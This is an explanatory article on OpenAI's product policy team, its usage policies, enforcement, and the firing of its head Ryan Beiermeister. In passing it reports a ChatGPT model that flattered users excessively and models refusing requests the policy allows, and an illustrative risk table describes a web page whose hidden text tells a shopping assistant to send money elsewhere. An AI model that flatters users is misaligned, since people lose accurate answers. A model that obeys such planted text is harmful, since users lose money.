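# OpenAI's product policy team and Ryan Beiermeister's tenure as its head

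## What is OpenAI's product policy team?

In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who ran its product policy team. She had told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode", a ChatGPT setting for erotic text. A Wall Street Journal report, which Futurism and other outlets picked up, drew attention to the team, which few people outside the industry had heard of. OpenAI said that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she calls "absolutely false", and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

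In the technology industry, "product policy" means the rules a company sets for people who use its products, and also the staff who write those rules. OpenAI's description of its product policy team has hardly changed since at least April 2025. *Product Policy Manager*, an OpenAI job posting from that month for a role advising product teams, described the team as responsible for the "development, implementation, enforcement, and communication" of the policies on using OpenAI's services. Those services included ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the API, which outside developers use to build on OpenAI's models. *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships*, a posting on the company's site in September 2026, used the same four nouns.

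Development means drafting the rules, such as a ban on using the services for real-money gambling. Implementation means turning a rule into something an engineer can build. In a general posting for a *Product Policy Manager*, OpenAI sought someone to write standards and enforcement protocols that other teams could use in "building integrity systems" ("integrity" is the industry's word for catching abuse). Enforcement is what happens to a person who breaks a rule, from a warning to the loss of an account. OpenAI once advertised a separate post with the same title just for penalty systems. Communication covers the published text and whatever the company tells a user it is about to penalise.

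That published text is the usage policies, a few pages that apply to everyone from a teenager with a free account to a company building on the API. The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bans a long list of uses, including weapons development, harassment, facial recognition databases made without people's consent, academic dishonesty and political campaigning. Someone who breaks the rules may lose access, and anyone who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal.

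### Where the rules came from

The document is older than the team in its present form. OpenAI's changelog for it goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tweet and Instagram generators. The rules then mostly governed which applications developers could launch, and developers had to submit an application and wait for approval. In October 2022 OpenAI dropped the wait for developers who complied with its policies. On 9 November it dropped registration too, saying it would monitor for violations with both automated and manual methods. ChatGPT came out three weeks later. In February 2023 OpenAI merged its separate rules on use cases and content into a single set of usage policies, and in October 2025 it applied that set to all its products.

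The work therefore moved from vetting applications in advance to monitoring what people do afterwards, and a company that monitors hundreds of millions of users needs people to write penalties and appeals. The changelog doesn't name staff or teams, so it is unclear who drafted the early versions before Beiermeister's time. In the April 2025 posting, OpenAI called the person it wanted to hire an "early member" of product policy. Recruiters often use such phrases, but this one suggests that the team was still young when the rules were already four years old.

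### Between growth and safety

OpenAI's product policy team has two functions, according to Brian Fuller, a product policy leader at the company. It advises the people building products on safety, integrity, policy and sometimes legal questions, and it is responsible for all the rules on what users may and may not ask of ChatGPT. Fuller said another team advises on the working conditions of the contractors who label training data. The fullest public account from inside the team is his interview with Kevin Frazier on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law, whose transcript was published in August 2025 (Frazier and Fuller, 2025).

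He also said that the team was part of OpenAI's strategy organisation. Fuller said that product policy broadly sets the company's strategy on safety and integrity, but that the company's top-level business goals and the regulatory environment inform all of the team's choices. For ChatGPT, the long-term business goal was to have more people using the product and finding it useful. The team weighed that goal against privacy (how much data a product uses, and whether users understand this) and integrity (how strict the monitoring should be, and when to penalise someone). In its general posting, OpenAI likewise asked for advice based on "empathy for the technical and business goals of the company".

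A team with that brief is more like a company's own lawyers than an inspector, because its job is to help the product ship in an acceptable form. One advantage is that advisers close to the company's plans hear about a product early in its design, while an outside checker often hears about it only once the launch date is fixed. The drawback is that the same people have to consider both the growth target and the objection to it.

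The usage policies show this mixture as well. In the November 2026 version, OpenAI clarified its existing restrictions on training other models. Customers may not use its models' outputs to train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. OpenAI says this is for safety, because training on outputs can pass on capabilities without the safeguards that came with them. That may well be true, but a company would also write this rule to hold off competitors, and its scope, limited to substitutes for OpenAI's models, fits the commercial reason at least as well.

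Fuller was describing the summer of 2025, and the team may have moved since. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported a reshuffle in April 2026 in which the chief operating officer took on special projects and two other top executives went on leave.

### The groups people confuse it with

Gizmodo reported the firing under the headline *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, although the article correctly gave Beiermeister's title as vice president of product policy. A reader could easily have concluded from the headline that OpenAI had fired the head of its safety research. Several groups at the company have "policy" or "safety" in their names or job descriptions, and they do quite different work.

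Global affairs deals with governments. In June, OpenAI (2026) published its public policy agenda under that heading, setting out what the company wants from lawmakers on matters such as youth protection, workforce transition and global standards. In most political reporting, OpenAI's "policy team" refers to global affairs. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) tied the team's growth to the spread of bipartisan efforts to regulate AI across the United States. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company also hired Dean Ball, the architect of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, to lead another new policy team. Fuller and his colleagues in product policy follow the news from Brussels and Washington closely, because a rule that ignores coming legislation will not last. They use that knowledge to advise engineers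 and do not lobby.

Model policy is the group most easily mistaken for product policy. It belongs to Safety Systems, the part of OpenAI that works on making models safe to deploy, and it defines how the models should respond in sensitive areas. OpenAI's job posting *Model Policy Manager* lists the group's focus areas as catastrophic risk, mental health, teen safety and multimodal safety, which covers images, sound and video as well as text. The manager would build taxonomies of chemical and biological risk for use in training data, tests and monitoring.

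Product policy and model policy cover almost all the same subjects. OpenAI's *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager*, *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager* and *Product Policy* (2026), a youth post, show that product policy has advertised for its own specialists too. Model policy regulates the model's conduct, while product policy regulates users' conduct. If a user asks ChatGPT how to make a pathogen spread more easily, model policy works out what the model should answer. Product policy works out whether the user has broken a rule by asking, and what legitimate researchers may use the tools for.

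OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. It contains hard rules that no user or developer can override and a larger set of defaults that they can. No single team maintains it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group drawn from different functions approves the final text. OpenAI last revised it on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and thought the new one much like the old in philosophy and in practice.

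Preparedness is OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk from the most capable models. The Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. None of these thresholds concerns erotic text. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

Operations and integrity staff do the daily work of reviewing accounts and building the systems that detect abuse. They apply rules that the product policy team has written. OpenAI advertised for someone to keep this running smoothly in *Program Manager, Product Policy*, which listed coordination with "ops" among the duties.

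The last group, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, is outside the company. OpenAI set up this panel of specialists in October 2025 to advise it on users' mental health. Product policy is also involved in outside advice more generally. In the partnerships posting, OpenAI sought someone to set up and manage advisory councils and track how their guidance informs decisions. A year earlier, Fuller had said that the team used only a small group of outside policy advisers because anyone it needed often was easier to hire.

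| Group | What it decides or does | Document it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Product policy | Sets what users and developers may do; advises product teams on risk | Usage policies |
| Global affairs | Sets out what OpenAI wants from governments | Public policy agenda |
| Model policy (Safety Systems) | Defines how models should respond in sensitive areas | Internal model policies and risk taxonomies; contributes to the shared Model Spec |
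| Preparedness | Judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and what safeguards it then needs | Preparedness Framework |
| Operations and integrity | Review accounts and detect abuse | None in public; they work from product policy's protocols |
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Decides nothing; advises on mental health | None |

### One request for erotic fiction

Suppose a 34-year-old woman writing a romance novel asks ChatGPT for an explicit scene between two consenting adult characters.

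The usage policies determine whether the novelist may ask, so the question falls to product policy. The current text doesn't ban erotic fiction about consenting adults. It does ban "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which was in force while people inside OpenAI were arguing about adult mode, contains the same line. OpenAI's 2026 changelog mentions no loosening of the rules on sexual content, so the 2025 text was probably just as permissive on this point. The novelist has broken no rule, and nobody should suspend her account.

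Whether the model should write the scene is a separate question, governed by the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, summarizes the February 2025 version as treating erotica as sensitive content, which the model could produce only in appropriate contexts. An ordinary chat might well not qualify, so the model could refuse her request even though OpenAI's policy allowed it. Users noticed this gap and resented it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one user complained that ChatGPT had permanently ruled out explicit content, even though Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised in October 2025 to allow erotica for adults. ChatGPT's statements are poor evidence of OpenAI's plans, but the user was right that the model can refuse requests the policy allows.

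OpenAI also has to decide whether to launch a product in which the answer is yes, as it did with adult mode. Neither the usage policies nor the Model Spec settles that decision. Someone has to judge whether the demand is worth the risk and whether the company can tell adults from children well enough. If the novelist were 15, the usage policies would forbid exposing her to sexual content, and the Model Spec would add further safeguards for under-18s. Whether the launch is wise depends on whether age prediction, the software that estimates a user's age from account signals and behaviour, can tell her from a 34-year-old.

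The rules Beiermeister's team owned were therefore probably not what prevented ChatGPT users from getting erotic text. The dispute was over a launch, and the team's recognised role in launches was to advise.

### Advising and deciding

A decision right is the recognised power to approve, block or change a launch. An adviser without one can still have great influence if the people with that power tend to listen.

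Fuller says his team "owns" and "controls" the usage policies but "advises" product groups, which suggests it has less authority over products than over the policies. Frazier asked him, half joking, whether product policy was simply someone that everybody had to high-five in the hall before a release, "and that's the check mark". Fuller did not claim that his team gives such a sign-off, and instead described a procedure in which it brings other teams together to list a product's risks and propose measures to remove or reduce them. It then seeks agreement across the company, including from the people building the product. The need for agreement gives product policy a chance to hold out for a stronger safeguard, but it also gives the product team a chance to resist one.

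The job postings are consistent with Fuller. They describe advising "partner teams and company leadership" and don't mention a power to stop anything. This is weak evidence, since few employers mention veto power in a job posting. The jobs are senior. The general product policy manager's job paid $345,000 plus equity and called for at least seven years' experience, while the model policy job on biological and chemical risk paid between $207,000 and $295,000.

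The limits of the team's power are unclear, even over its own document, the usage policies. Under these policies, OpenAI may grant particular partners case-by-case exceptions to some restrictions, and it must approve any national security or law enforcement use in advance. The policies give these powers to "OpenAI" without naming a team or an officer. The company's organisation chart is not public either, so outsiders cannot look up whom the head of product policy answers to, how many people work on the team, who settles disagreements between product policy and model policy, or who must approve a launch like adult mode.

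## How does the team write a rule and prepare a product for launch?

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's launch procedure comes from one long answer in Frazier and Fuller. Frazier had asked how closely product policy works with the engineers, from the first idea for a model to its release. GPT-5 was about to come out, and Fuller would not discuss any particular model, but he described the routine for products in general. He noted that he went to law school and would be no help with code.

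When a team has an idea for something to build, it sketches the features it expects, makes some images of what the product might look like, and sends both to product policy. The product is still mostly drawings at that stage, so it is easy to change. OpenAI recommends the same early start to outside developers, and its *Build with child safety in mind* warns them against retrofitting safeguards into a product that has already become complex.

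Product policy then brings together people from across the company for one or more long brainstorming sessions, where they list everything that could go wrong. Fuller didn't say who attends, but OpenAI said in its April 2025 job posting for product advisers that an adviser would have to align product, legal, research, intelligence teams, global affairs and communications.

The risks go into what Fuller called a "big matrix". The group proposes mitigations, measures that would remove or greatly reduce each risk. Everyone has to accept them, including the people building the product. The mitigations must also fit the team's vision for the product, and the team must be able to build them with the resources it has. Once they are in place, staff test them. If a test fails, the team tries again.

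Much of the adviser's work is writing done around those meetings. The posting asked for someone to write and rank risk assessments for new products and features. The adviser also had to supply "operationalizable implementation standards", which means instructions precise enough for an engineer to build from and a tester to check. The job included explaining public policy to engineers and engineering to everyone else. Fuller said that work on any product begins with a look at regulation around the world. He added that time pressure varies and that some products have concrete milestones on a fast schedule.

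OpenAI handles catastrophic risks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead. A feature that might embarrass users, cost them money or upset a child falls far below the framework's thresholds, so the company probably uses the matrix to deal with it before launch.

### An illustration: a shopping assistant

Fuller gave no example of a real matrix, so the one in the table is invented. It covers a hypothetical OpenAI assistant that finds goods online, fills a basket and pays.

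| Outcome to avoid | Proposed mitigation | Test | Likely objection from the builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant buys the wrong thing | The user confirms every payment | Volunteers place 500 orders, many of them vaguely worded | Constant confirmations defeat the purpose |
| A shop's web page contains hidden text telling the assistant to send money elsewhere | The assistant treats text on web pages as information and never as orders | Hired attackers build booby-trapped shops | Making this reliable would take months |
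| A seller uses the assistant to post hundreds of fake reviews | A rule against fake reviews, and a daily limit on posting | Staff try to post reviews in bulk | Honest customers post reviews too |
| A 13-year-old orders alcohol | Adults only | Testers create accounts that look like a teenager's | The product loses its younger users |

The first objection is about the product's vision. If people want the assistant so they can stop thinking about shopping, having to confirm every tube of toothpaste spoils the product, and the two sides might settle on confirming only payments above $50. The second is about resources, and the answer may be to launch later or without payments. The third row is different because no technical measure can reliably distinguish a paid review from a sincere one, so OpenAI would have to write a rule and catch some offenders afterwards.

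OpenAI made some similar choices for ChatGPT agent, a tool released in July 2025 that can carry out tasks on the web. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (OpenAI, 2025) limited it to adults and prohibited false reviews, fake storefronts, automated stock trading and hiding AI's role in a task. Most of these rules follow from OpenAI's general usage policies, which already ban fraud and scams. The product guidelines mainly apply that ban to specific things a person might try with the agent.

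### Has the process ever failed?

Fuller told Frazier, "I've never seen this process not work as it's supposed to." He credited the people who run the tests, who understand what failure would mean. Frazier asked whether staff could speak up if they thought a mitigation would not work. Fuller replied that he had never seen anyone "sandbag" a test. He meant designing a test to reach a conclusion chosen in advance, which is harder to spot than faking the data.

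He was in a position to know, but he had been at OpenAI for no more than about two years when he gave the interview. Before that he spent 12 years at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. He was also speaking publicly about his own employer, on a podcast where he called product policy the coolest organisation in the company.

A bigger difficulty is defining failure. If a failed test sends the team back to revise, the process is working. It fails only when a product goes out with a problem that the matrix should have caught, and a recent ChatGPT model may be an example. Earlier in the same interview, Frazier had brought up the model, which flattered its users to an absurd degree, and had asked who in product policy "dropped the ball". Fuller answered that affirming what people say helps them feel understood, that a model can go too far in this, and that the company began work on a fix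 as soon as it knew. He didn't say whether anyone had listed flattery as a risk or tested for it before the release. Either the model went through the procedure, which missed the problem, or it skipped the procedure, and neither fits well with a process that always works.

Fuller's account also leaves out what happens when the team doesn't get buy-in from everyone. He described what happens "when we get buy-in," and Frazier didn't ask about the other case.

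Yet Fuller expects people to disagree and thinks they should. He asked listeners to imagine a society where you are perfectly safe but have no privacy, because police officers stand by your bed at night and follow you into the toilet. In the opposite society, the police are not allowed to investigate anything. He argued that a company needs people who lean each way, or it will end up at one of these extremes. That seems right, but people who lean different ways will sometimes fail to persuade each other, and somebody then has to decide. At OpenAI that is presumably a senior executive, but Fuller named no person, committee or rule.

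The requirement that mitigations fit the product's vision makes sense for most products, because a safeguard that ruins the product is useless. But the most thorough mitigation is not to launch at all, and that can never fit the vision of a team that wants to launch. The procedure is therefore good for working out how to release something, but much weaker for deciding whether to release it. This weakness hardly matters for a shopping assistant, but it matters a great deal when the feature itself is the risk, as with adult mode, where OpenAI could try to keep erotic text away from children but could not remove it from the product.

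### The rulebook

Whatever the builders cannot prevent by design, OpenAI has to forbid. In the current usage policies, OpenAI sorts its prohibitions under five headings.

"Protect people" is the longest list of general bans, with 12 entries ranging from threats and self-harm to gambling and unsolicited safety testing. "Respect privacy" covers surveillance and profiling, including social scoring and attempts to predict from someone's personal traits whether they will commit a crime. "Keep young people safe" has one part on sexual exploitation, which OpenAI reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and another on teenagers' own use. The second part bans encouraging minors to diet unhealthily, shaming their bodies, and engaging them in sexual or violent roleplay. "Empower people" covers deception and leaving important decisions to a machine. The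 last heading covers customers' use of OpenAI's outputs to train other models.

Some of these, like the one on gambling, are flat bans. Many of the others forbid an activity only when something is missing:

| Activity | What makes it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Using a person's face or voice in a way that could pass for real | That person's consent |
| Offering others an AI tool that gives tailored legal, medical or other licensed advice | Appropriate involvement of a licensed professional |
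| Automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, credit, insurance and migration | Human review |
| Inferring people's emotions at work or school | A medical or safety need |

Much of the skill in drafting goes into that second column. Under the last rule, an airline could probably monitor its pilots for panic, but a call centre could not monitor its staff for cheerfulness. The words "building or offering" limit the rule on licensed advice to people who make or provide tools for others. A man who asks ChatGPT about his own rash does not break it, but a company does if it sells a rash-diagnosis app with no doctor involved.

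When OpenAI revised the policies in 2025, many people took an earlier form of this rule to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. The law firm Baker Donelson corrected this for its clients. Its *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explained that the revision covered both business and personal accounts, and that the tools would go on working as before. The revision changed only what customers may do with an answer.

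OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access wherever it "reasonably" thinks this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Someone could therefore lose access without breaking any rule on the list, so the list is an incomplete guide to what can get people into trouble. Such clauses are common, and a company facing a new kind of abuse would want one.

### What a business may change

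Businesses that build on OpenAI's models must follow the usage policies like everybody else. According to OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, businesses sign a services agreement, while individuals accept terms of use. But businesses have a good deal of control over how the model behaves in their own apps, and for that they need the Model Spec.

The Model Spec works by ranking instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of 27 October that year, has five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. (The tutoring and debating examples in the table are illustrations.)

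| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody | No help with making a bomb |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The business, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI; the business can replace the defaults | A tutoring app tells the model to stick to maths |
| User | The person typing, with some defaults from OpenAI | The business; either can replace the defaults by saying so | A debating app tells the model to argue only one side |
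| Guideline | OpenAI | The business or the user, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

A business can set the tone, narrow the subject, and switch off some of the defaults that ordinary ChatGPT users get. It can also be stricter than OpenAI. OpenAI gives developers this latitude partly because it expects those who restrict users needlessly to lose them to competitors. Developers also don't have to adopt all of OpenAI's promises about its own products. For example, OpenAI commits to making the important rules behind ChatGPT's behaviour transparent to users, but only encourages developers to do the same.

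Businesses, developers and users outside OpenAI can't change rules at the top two levels. The system level is the relevant one in a dispute about erotic text because it lets OpenAI treat adults and teenagers differently without rewriting the rules for everyone.

OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently in October 2026. The latest version updates the chain of command, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that developers still direct their applications within boundaries OpenAI sets.

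A model can follow the Model Spec while the app's owner breaks the usage policies. Under the 2025 Model Spec, the owner of the debating app may tell the model to drop its usual objectivity and argue for one side. If the owner uses the same instruction to sell pensioners a worthless investment, the model may not detect the fraud, because it has only the conversation to go on. The owner has still committed fraud under the usage policies, and OpenAI can close the account. This is the main reason for having separate rules for people. OpenAI wrote in its March 2026 essay on the Spec that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or what the user will do with its answer.

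In the same essay, OpenAI explained that it usually writes the Spec to describe model behaviour somewhere between now and three months ahead, so the models may lag behind it. A usage rule, by contrast, applies to customers from the day it takes effect.

### Detection and penalties

Social network users can report each other's posts, but most ChatGPT conversations have no other reader, so OpenAI depends heavily on software to find breaches. Automated tools check what people type and upload and what the model replies, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists blocklists, OpenAI's own reasoning models, classifiers that score content for signs of a breach, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. For child sexual abuse material,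 OpenAI also uses a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

At the second stage, people review the flagged conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement mainly about violence, describes trained reviewers who also consider the surrounding context and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach, or pass the case on for closer review. A few cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible threat to others. Reading the context is meant to protect novelists, historians and frightened people, whose messages can look much like a plan for violence. But reviewers mostly see conversations the software has flagged, so they can correct its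 false alarms far more easily than its misses.

Most people who trip a filter will never meet a reviewer. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and it may stop the user from sharing the chat. In a help article on account warnings from late 2026, OpenAI set out three penalties for accounts:

- A warning, which leaves the account open. For some breaches it comes with a deadline for putting things right.
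- A temporary safety suspension, which limits access for a time.
- Permanent closure, for serious breaches or for carrying on after a warning.

OpenAI doesn't have to take these in order. It says it has zero tolerance for the use of its tools to assist violence, and that it aims to revoke access immediately when it finds an offence that deserves a ban. It may then ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. It can also impose narrower penalties, such as stopping the distribution of a GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has customised for others, without closing the maker's account. OpenAI considers the law, the severity of the breach and the person's record when choosing a penalty.

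OpenAI wanted product policy to set the steps in its penalty system. It advertised for a manager with at least eight years in technology policy, ideally spent on the "strike" systems that other platforms use. The manager would design the enforcement system with the integrity and operations teams. The posting listed education, transparency, remediation and proportionality as considerations: whether users learn what they did wrong, whether they can repair it, and whether the punishment suits the offence. OpenAI also wanted data to show that penalties were working and reaching the right people. Fuller described the aim similarly, as helping people to do the right thing.

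The posting also asked for experience with both consumer products and developer platforms, because the same mistake can affect their users differently. If OpenAI closes a company's API account by mistake, the company's product may stop working for all its customers, while a student whose account is closed by mistake is the only one who loses a study aid.

It is less clear who maintains the system day to day. Product policy owns the rules, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company's "integrity and safety teams" monitor and refine its policies, processes and tools. That phrase may include product policy. It may also mean that the people who see the abuse rewrite the rules in practice, even though product policy formally owns them.

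### Appeals

A user who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal through a link in the email that announced the penalty, or through an online form if they can't access the email. Each decision needs its own appeal. The maker of a GPT can appeal inside the product or edit the GPT to remove the problem. If an appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the penalty. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* gives a target of 10 business days for reviewing appeals, though complex ones may take longer, and says the company will follow up only if it needs more information or has some to share.

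Some users have found the system less orderly. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one reported that the deactivation notice had no appeal link, only a line about contacting the help centre, and that the mistake was blocking live work. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, a user complained that OpenAI had rejected an appeal without explanation. Someone replied that nobody could safely review an account on a public forum and directed the user to the appeal form.

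These two complaints prove little, because people who win their appeals rarely say so on a forum, and an outsider can't tell whether either user had broken a rule. The missing link may also be an old fault, since the current help article tells users to expect one. Still, OpenAI says it "may" notify users of the details and reasons for a penalty, which is consistent with the complaint about explanations. Its statement on violence says that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", which is odd wording because an appeal is supposed to be able to change the outcome. None of these documents gives the share of appeals that succeed, which would be the simplest way to judge how often the first decision is wrong.

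### Why the rules are hard to word

Before he joined OpenAI, Fuller wrote the policies for all of Meta's AI models. Around 2023, a colleague asked him to write rules for a new image generator, and he started with the rules on nudity.

Meta already had detailed rules on nudity, because people upload naked photographs to Facebook and Instagram. The rules took account of what the person was wearing, how much skin was visible, the camera's position and the person's pose. Fuller thought he could do better with a much simpler rule. His rule was no genitals, and no visible nipples on women.

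He told Frazier that within a week he had taught the model to make "photorealistic Barbie dolls", people who were fully naked but lacked those parts.

The simple rule would have worked quite well for photographs. Real people have the usual anatomy, so banning pictures of it bans most pictures of naked people. Nobody had thought to write down that assumption, and it doesn't hold for an image generator, which can produce naked bodies without it. The images could comply exactly with the rule and still be what Meta was trying to avoid. Fuller concluded that writing rules for AI models is a different job from writing rules for what people post.

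He also concluded that he should not write them alone, so he, Creighton Davis from Meta's legal team and Chloe Bakalar from its engineering organisation set up a system for making policy together. OpenAI's brainstorming sessions follow the same idea, whether or not he brought it with him. An engineer in the room might have asked what the model would draw in place of the missing parts.

Writing the purpose into the rule, as in "no sexualised nudity", might avoid the trap, but two reviewers may disagree about what counts as sexualised. OpenAI has met the same problem in the Model Spec. It wrote in the March 2026 essay that "be honest" is a good value but doesn't settle cases. It wants rules clear enough that one reader can write an answer and a second can clearly tell whether it is allowed, so it adds short examples near the difficult boundaries. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco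 company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

Examples help only if they are hard enough. An easy example of nudity would not have fixed Fuller's rule. Mowshowitz complained that the answers to many of the new examples in the October 2026 Spec are obvious for several reasons, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in a difficult case.

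The usage policies can be vaguer than rules that go into a model's training, because trained people apply the policies to doubtful cases, while no reviewer checks each of the model's answers. The policies ban exposing minors to "age-inappropriate content" and give a few examples, and a reviewer can work out the rest.

After telling the nudity story, Fuller gave his own opinions, which he was careful to separate from OpenAI's. He thought adults should be able to view and interact with nudity because it is legal, and that private companies perhaps shouldn't censor legal material that people like and that isn't hurting them. He thought the public was slowly coming to see a slightly raunchy AI as "kind of fun", though he said there is a line somewhere. He wanted people to choose what kind of AI they deal with, and to know when they are talking to a raunchy one. He also thought the public had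 worried too much about rude words and too little about models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

He made an exception for teenagers. Meta's image generator had no age gate, which would have given adults and minors different versions of the product, so he had to write one rule for both. He thought it reasonable to keep nudity away from young teens. He held these views in July 2025, which suggests that Beiermeister's later opposition to adult mode did not simply reflect a general distaste for adult material on her team.

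## Who is Ryan Beiermeister, and what did her team do?

Ryan Beiermeister ran the team that Fuller described. Like him, she had come to OpenAI from Meta, but she had spent her career building products.

She studied political science at Northwestern University in Illinois and graduated summa cum laude. She was a champion in policy debate, in which pairs of students argue for and against a change in government policy and rely heavily on research. According to *Ryan Beiermeister*, a profile on the website of Founders Fund, the investment firm she later joined, she and her partner were the top-ranked pair in the United States. In 2012 she won the top speaker award at the college national championship, the fourth woman to do so since 1946.

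At Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses, she became a vice president and led the development of Gotham, a platform for military, intelligence and civil agencies. Gotham connects records from separate databases, so an analyst can see, for example, that two suspects once shared an address. Anyone building such a tool has to think about who may look up whom, and how to stop an officer from looking up an ex-wife. That work is fairly close to product policy, although Palantir works with agencies that have signed a contract and OpenAI with almost anyone who opens an account.

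She then became a product director at Meta. Both of her published biographies mention election integrity, which covers problems such as fake accounts and false information about how to vote. The Founders Fund biography also lists "social issue teams", while Slush's *Ryan Beiermeister*, a speaker profile for a startup conference in Helsinki, lists public health and youth safety. These could easily describe the same job. If the Slush profile is right, she arrived at OpenAI with experience protecting teenagers on a social network.

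The biographies differ more about her job at OpenAI. Founders Fund describes her as a vice president "leading AI safety work". Slush calls her vice president of product policy and describes her job as leading the policies and enforcement systems for responsible use. Slush's description fits OpenAI's job postings much better, and the Founders Fund description could mislead readers in the same way as Gizmodo's headline.

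Neither biography gives dates. Slush says she has built products for fourteen years, which would mean she started in about 2012, the year of her debating award. According to press reports of her firing, she joined OpenAI about two years before she left, so probably in 2024. She also started a mentoring programme for women at the company, according to the same reports, but neither biography mentions it.

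It is not clear who she reported to. Fuller placed product policy in OpenAI's strategy organisation, and Jason Kwon was then chief strategy officer, so she may have reported to him, directly or through someone else.

At least one more of her colleagues had also worked at Meta. According to an undated Stanford Law School speaker biography, Josh Lawson is a lawyer who "leads product policy work at OpenAI" and was once Meta's head of electoral and emerging risk. He had also been North Carolina's chief state elections counsel. Lawson, Beiermeister and Fuller were three senior people from Meta, two of whom had worked on elections there.

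### Whose rules were they?

OpenAI publishes its rules under the company's name, so it is hard to tell which team wrote what. The best evidence is Fuller's statement that product policy owns the usage policies. For most other measures from Beiermeister's tenure, an outsider can only infer the team's involvement by comparing the measure's subject with the team's responsibilities.

| Date | What OpenAI introduced | Evidence that product policy was responsible |
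|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | New legal prohibitions in the usage policies | Strong, because the team owns the document |
| April 2025 | An update that made GPT-4o flatter its users | None |
| July 2025 | Rules and safeguards for ChatGPT agent | Good for the written rules, weak for the technical safeguards |
| September 2025 | Rules and safeguards for Sora 2 | Good for the written rules, weak for the technical safeguards |
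| September 2025 | Parental controls | Weak: the subject fits, but OpenAI named no team |
| October 2025 | One set of usage policies for all products | Strong, because the team owns the document |
| November 2025 | Teen Safety Blueprint | Weak, and global affairs is at least as likely |
| December 2025 | Under-18 principles in the Model Spec | Weak, because many teams contribute to the Spec |

Even the strong evidence concerns the team rather than Beiermeister's own role. As its head, she was presumably accountable for both revisions of the usage policies, but she could have drafted them, only approved them, or lost an argument over them.

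### January 2025: European law for everyone

On 29 January 2025, OpenAI revised its usage policies to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", according to its changelog. Four days later, the first bans in the European Union's AI Act took effect. Article 5 of the Act prohibits eight uses of AI, and OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists them for customers.

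OpenAI has since replaced the January text, but much of it seems to survive in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of how compressing AI models affects their safety. The paper contains a list of "usage policies for LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), which the researchers gave to another model as a standard for scoring chatbots' answers. They did not attribute the list to OpenAI, and the last item, about advice for criminals, looks like their own addition. The rest matches what other sources report of OpenAI's rules, except that at least one qualification is missing.

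All eight European prohibitions have a counterpart in that list. OpenAI simplified them in January and again in October, and most of them became broader along the way:

| Practice | EU AI Act | January 2025 usage policies | October 2025 usage policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring people on their social behaviour | Banned if it leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated setting | Banned if it leads to unfavourable treatment | Banned |
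| Identifying people in public in real time, by their faces for example | Banned for law enforcement, with three exceptions | Banned for law enforcement | Banned for everyone |
| Building facial recognition databases | Banned if done by untargeted scraping of images | Banned without consent | Banned without consent |
| Exploiting people's vulnerabilities | Banned if it distorts behaviour and is likely to do significant harm | Banned if the vulnerability relates to age, disability or socioeconomic circumstances | Banned |
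| Inferring emotions at work or school | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | The same | The same |

OpenAI left out the European exceptions for live identification, which cover searches for missing people, imminent threats to life and certain criminal suspects. It also applied the rules everywhere, so a police force in Texas could not use ChatGPT for something that only European law forbade. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed in April under a voluntary international scheme, confirms this for one of the eight rules. In it, OpenAI wrote that it "universally" disallowed sorting people by biometric data to infer attributes such as their political opinions.

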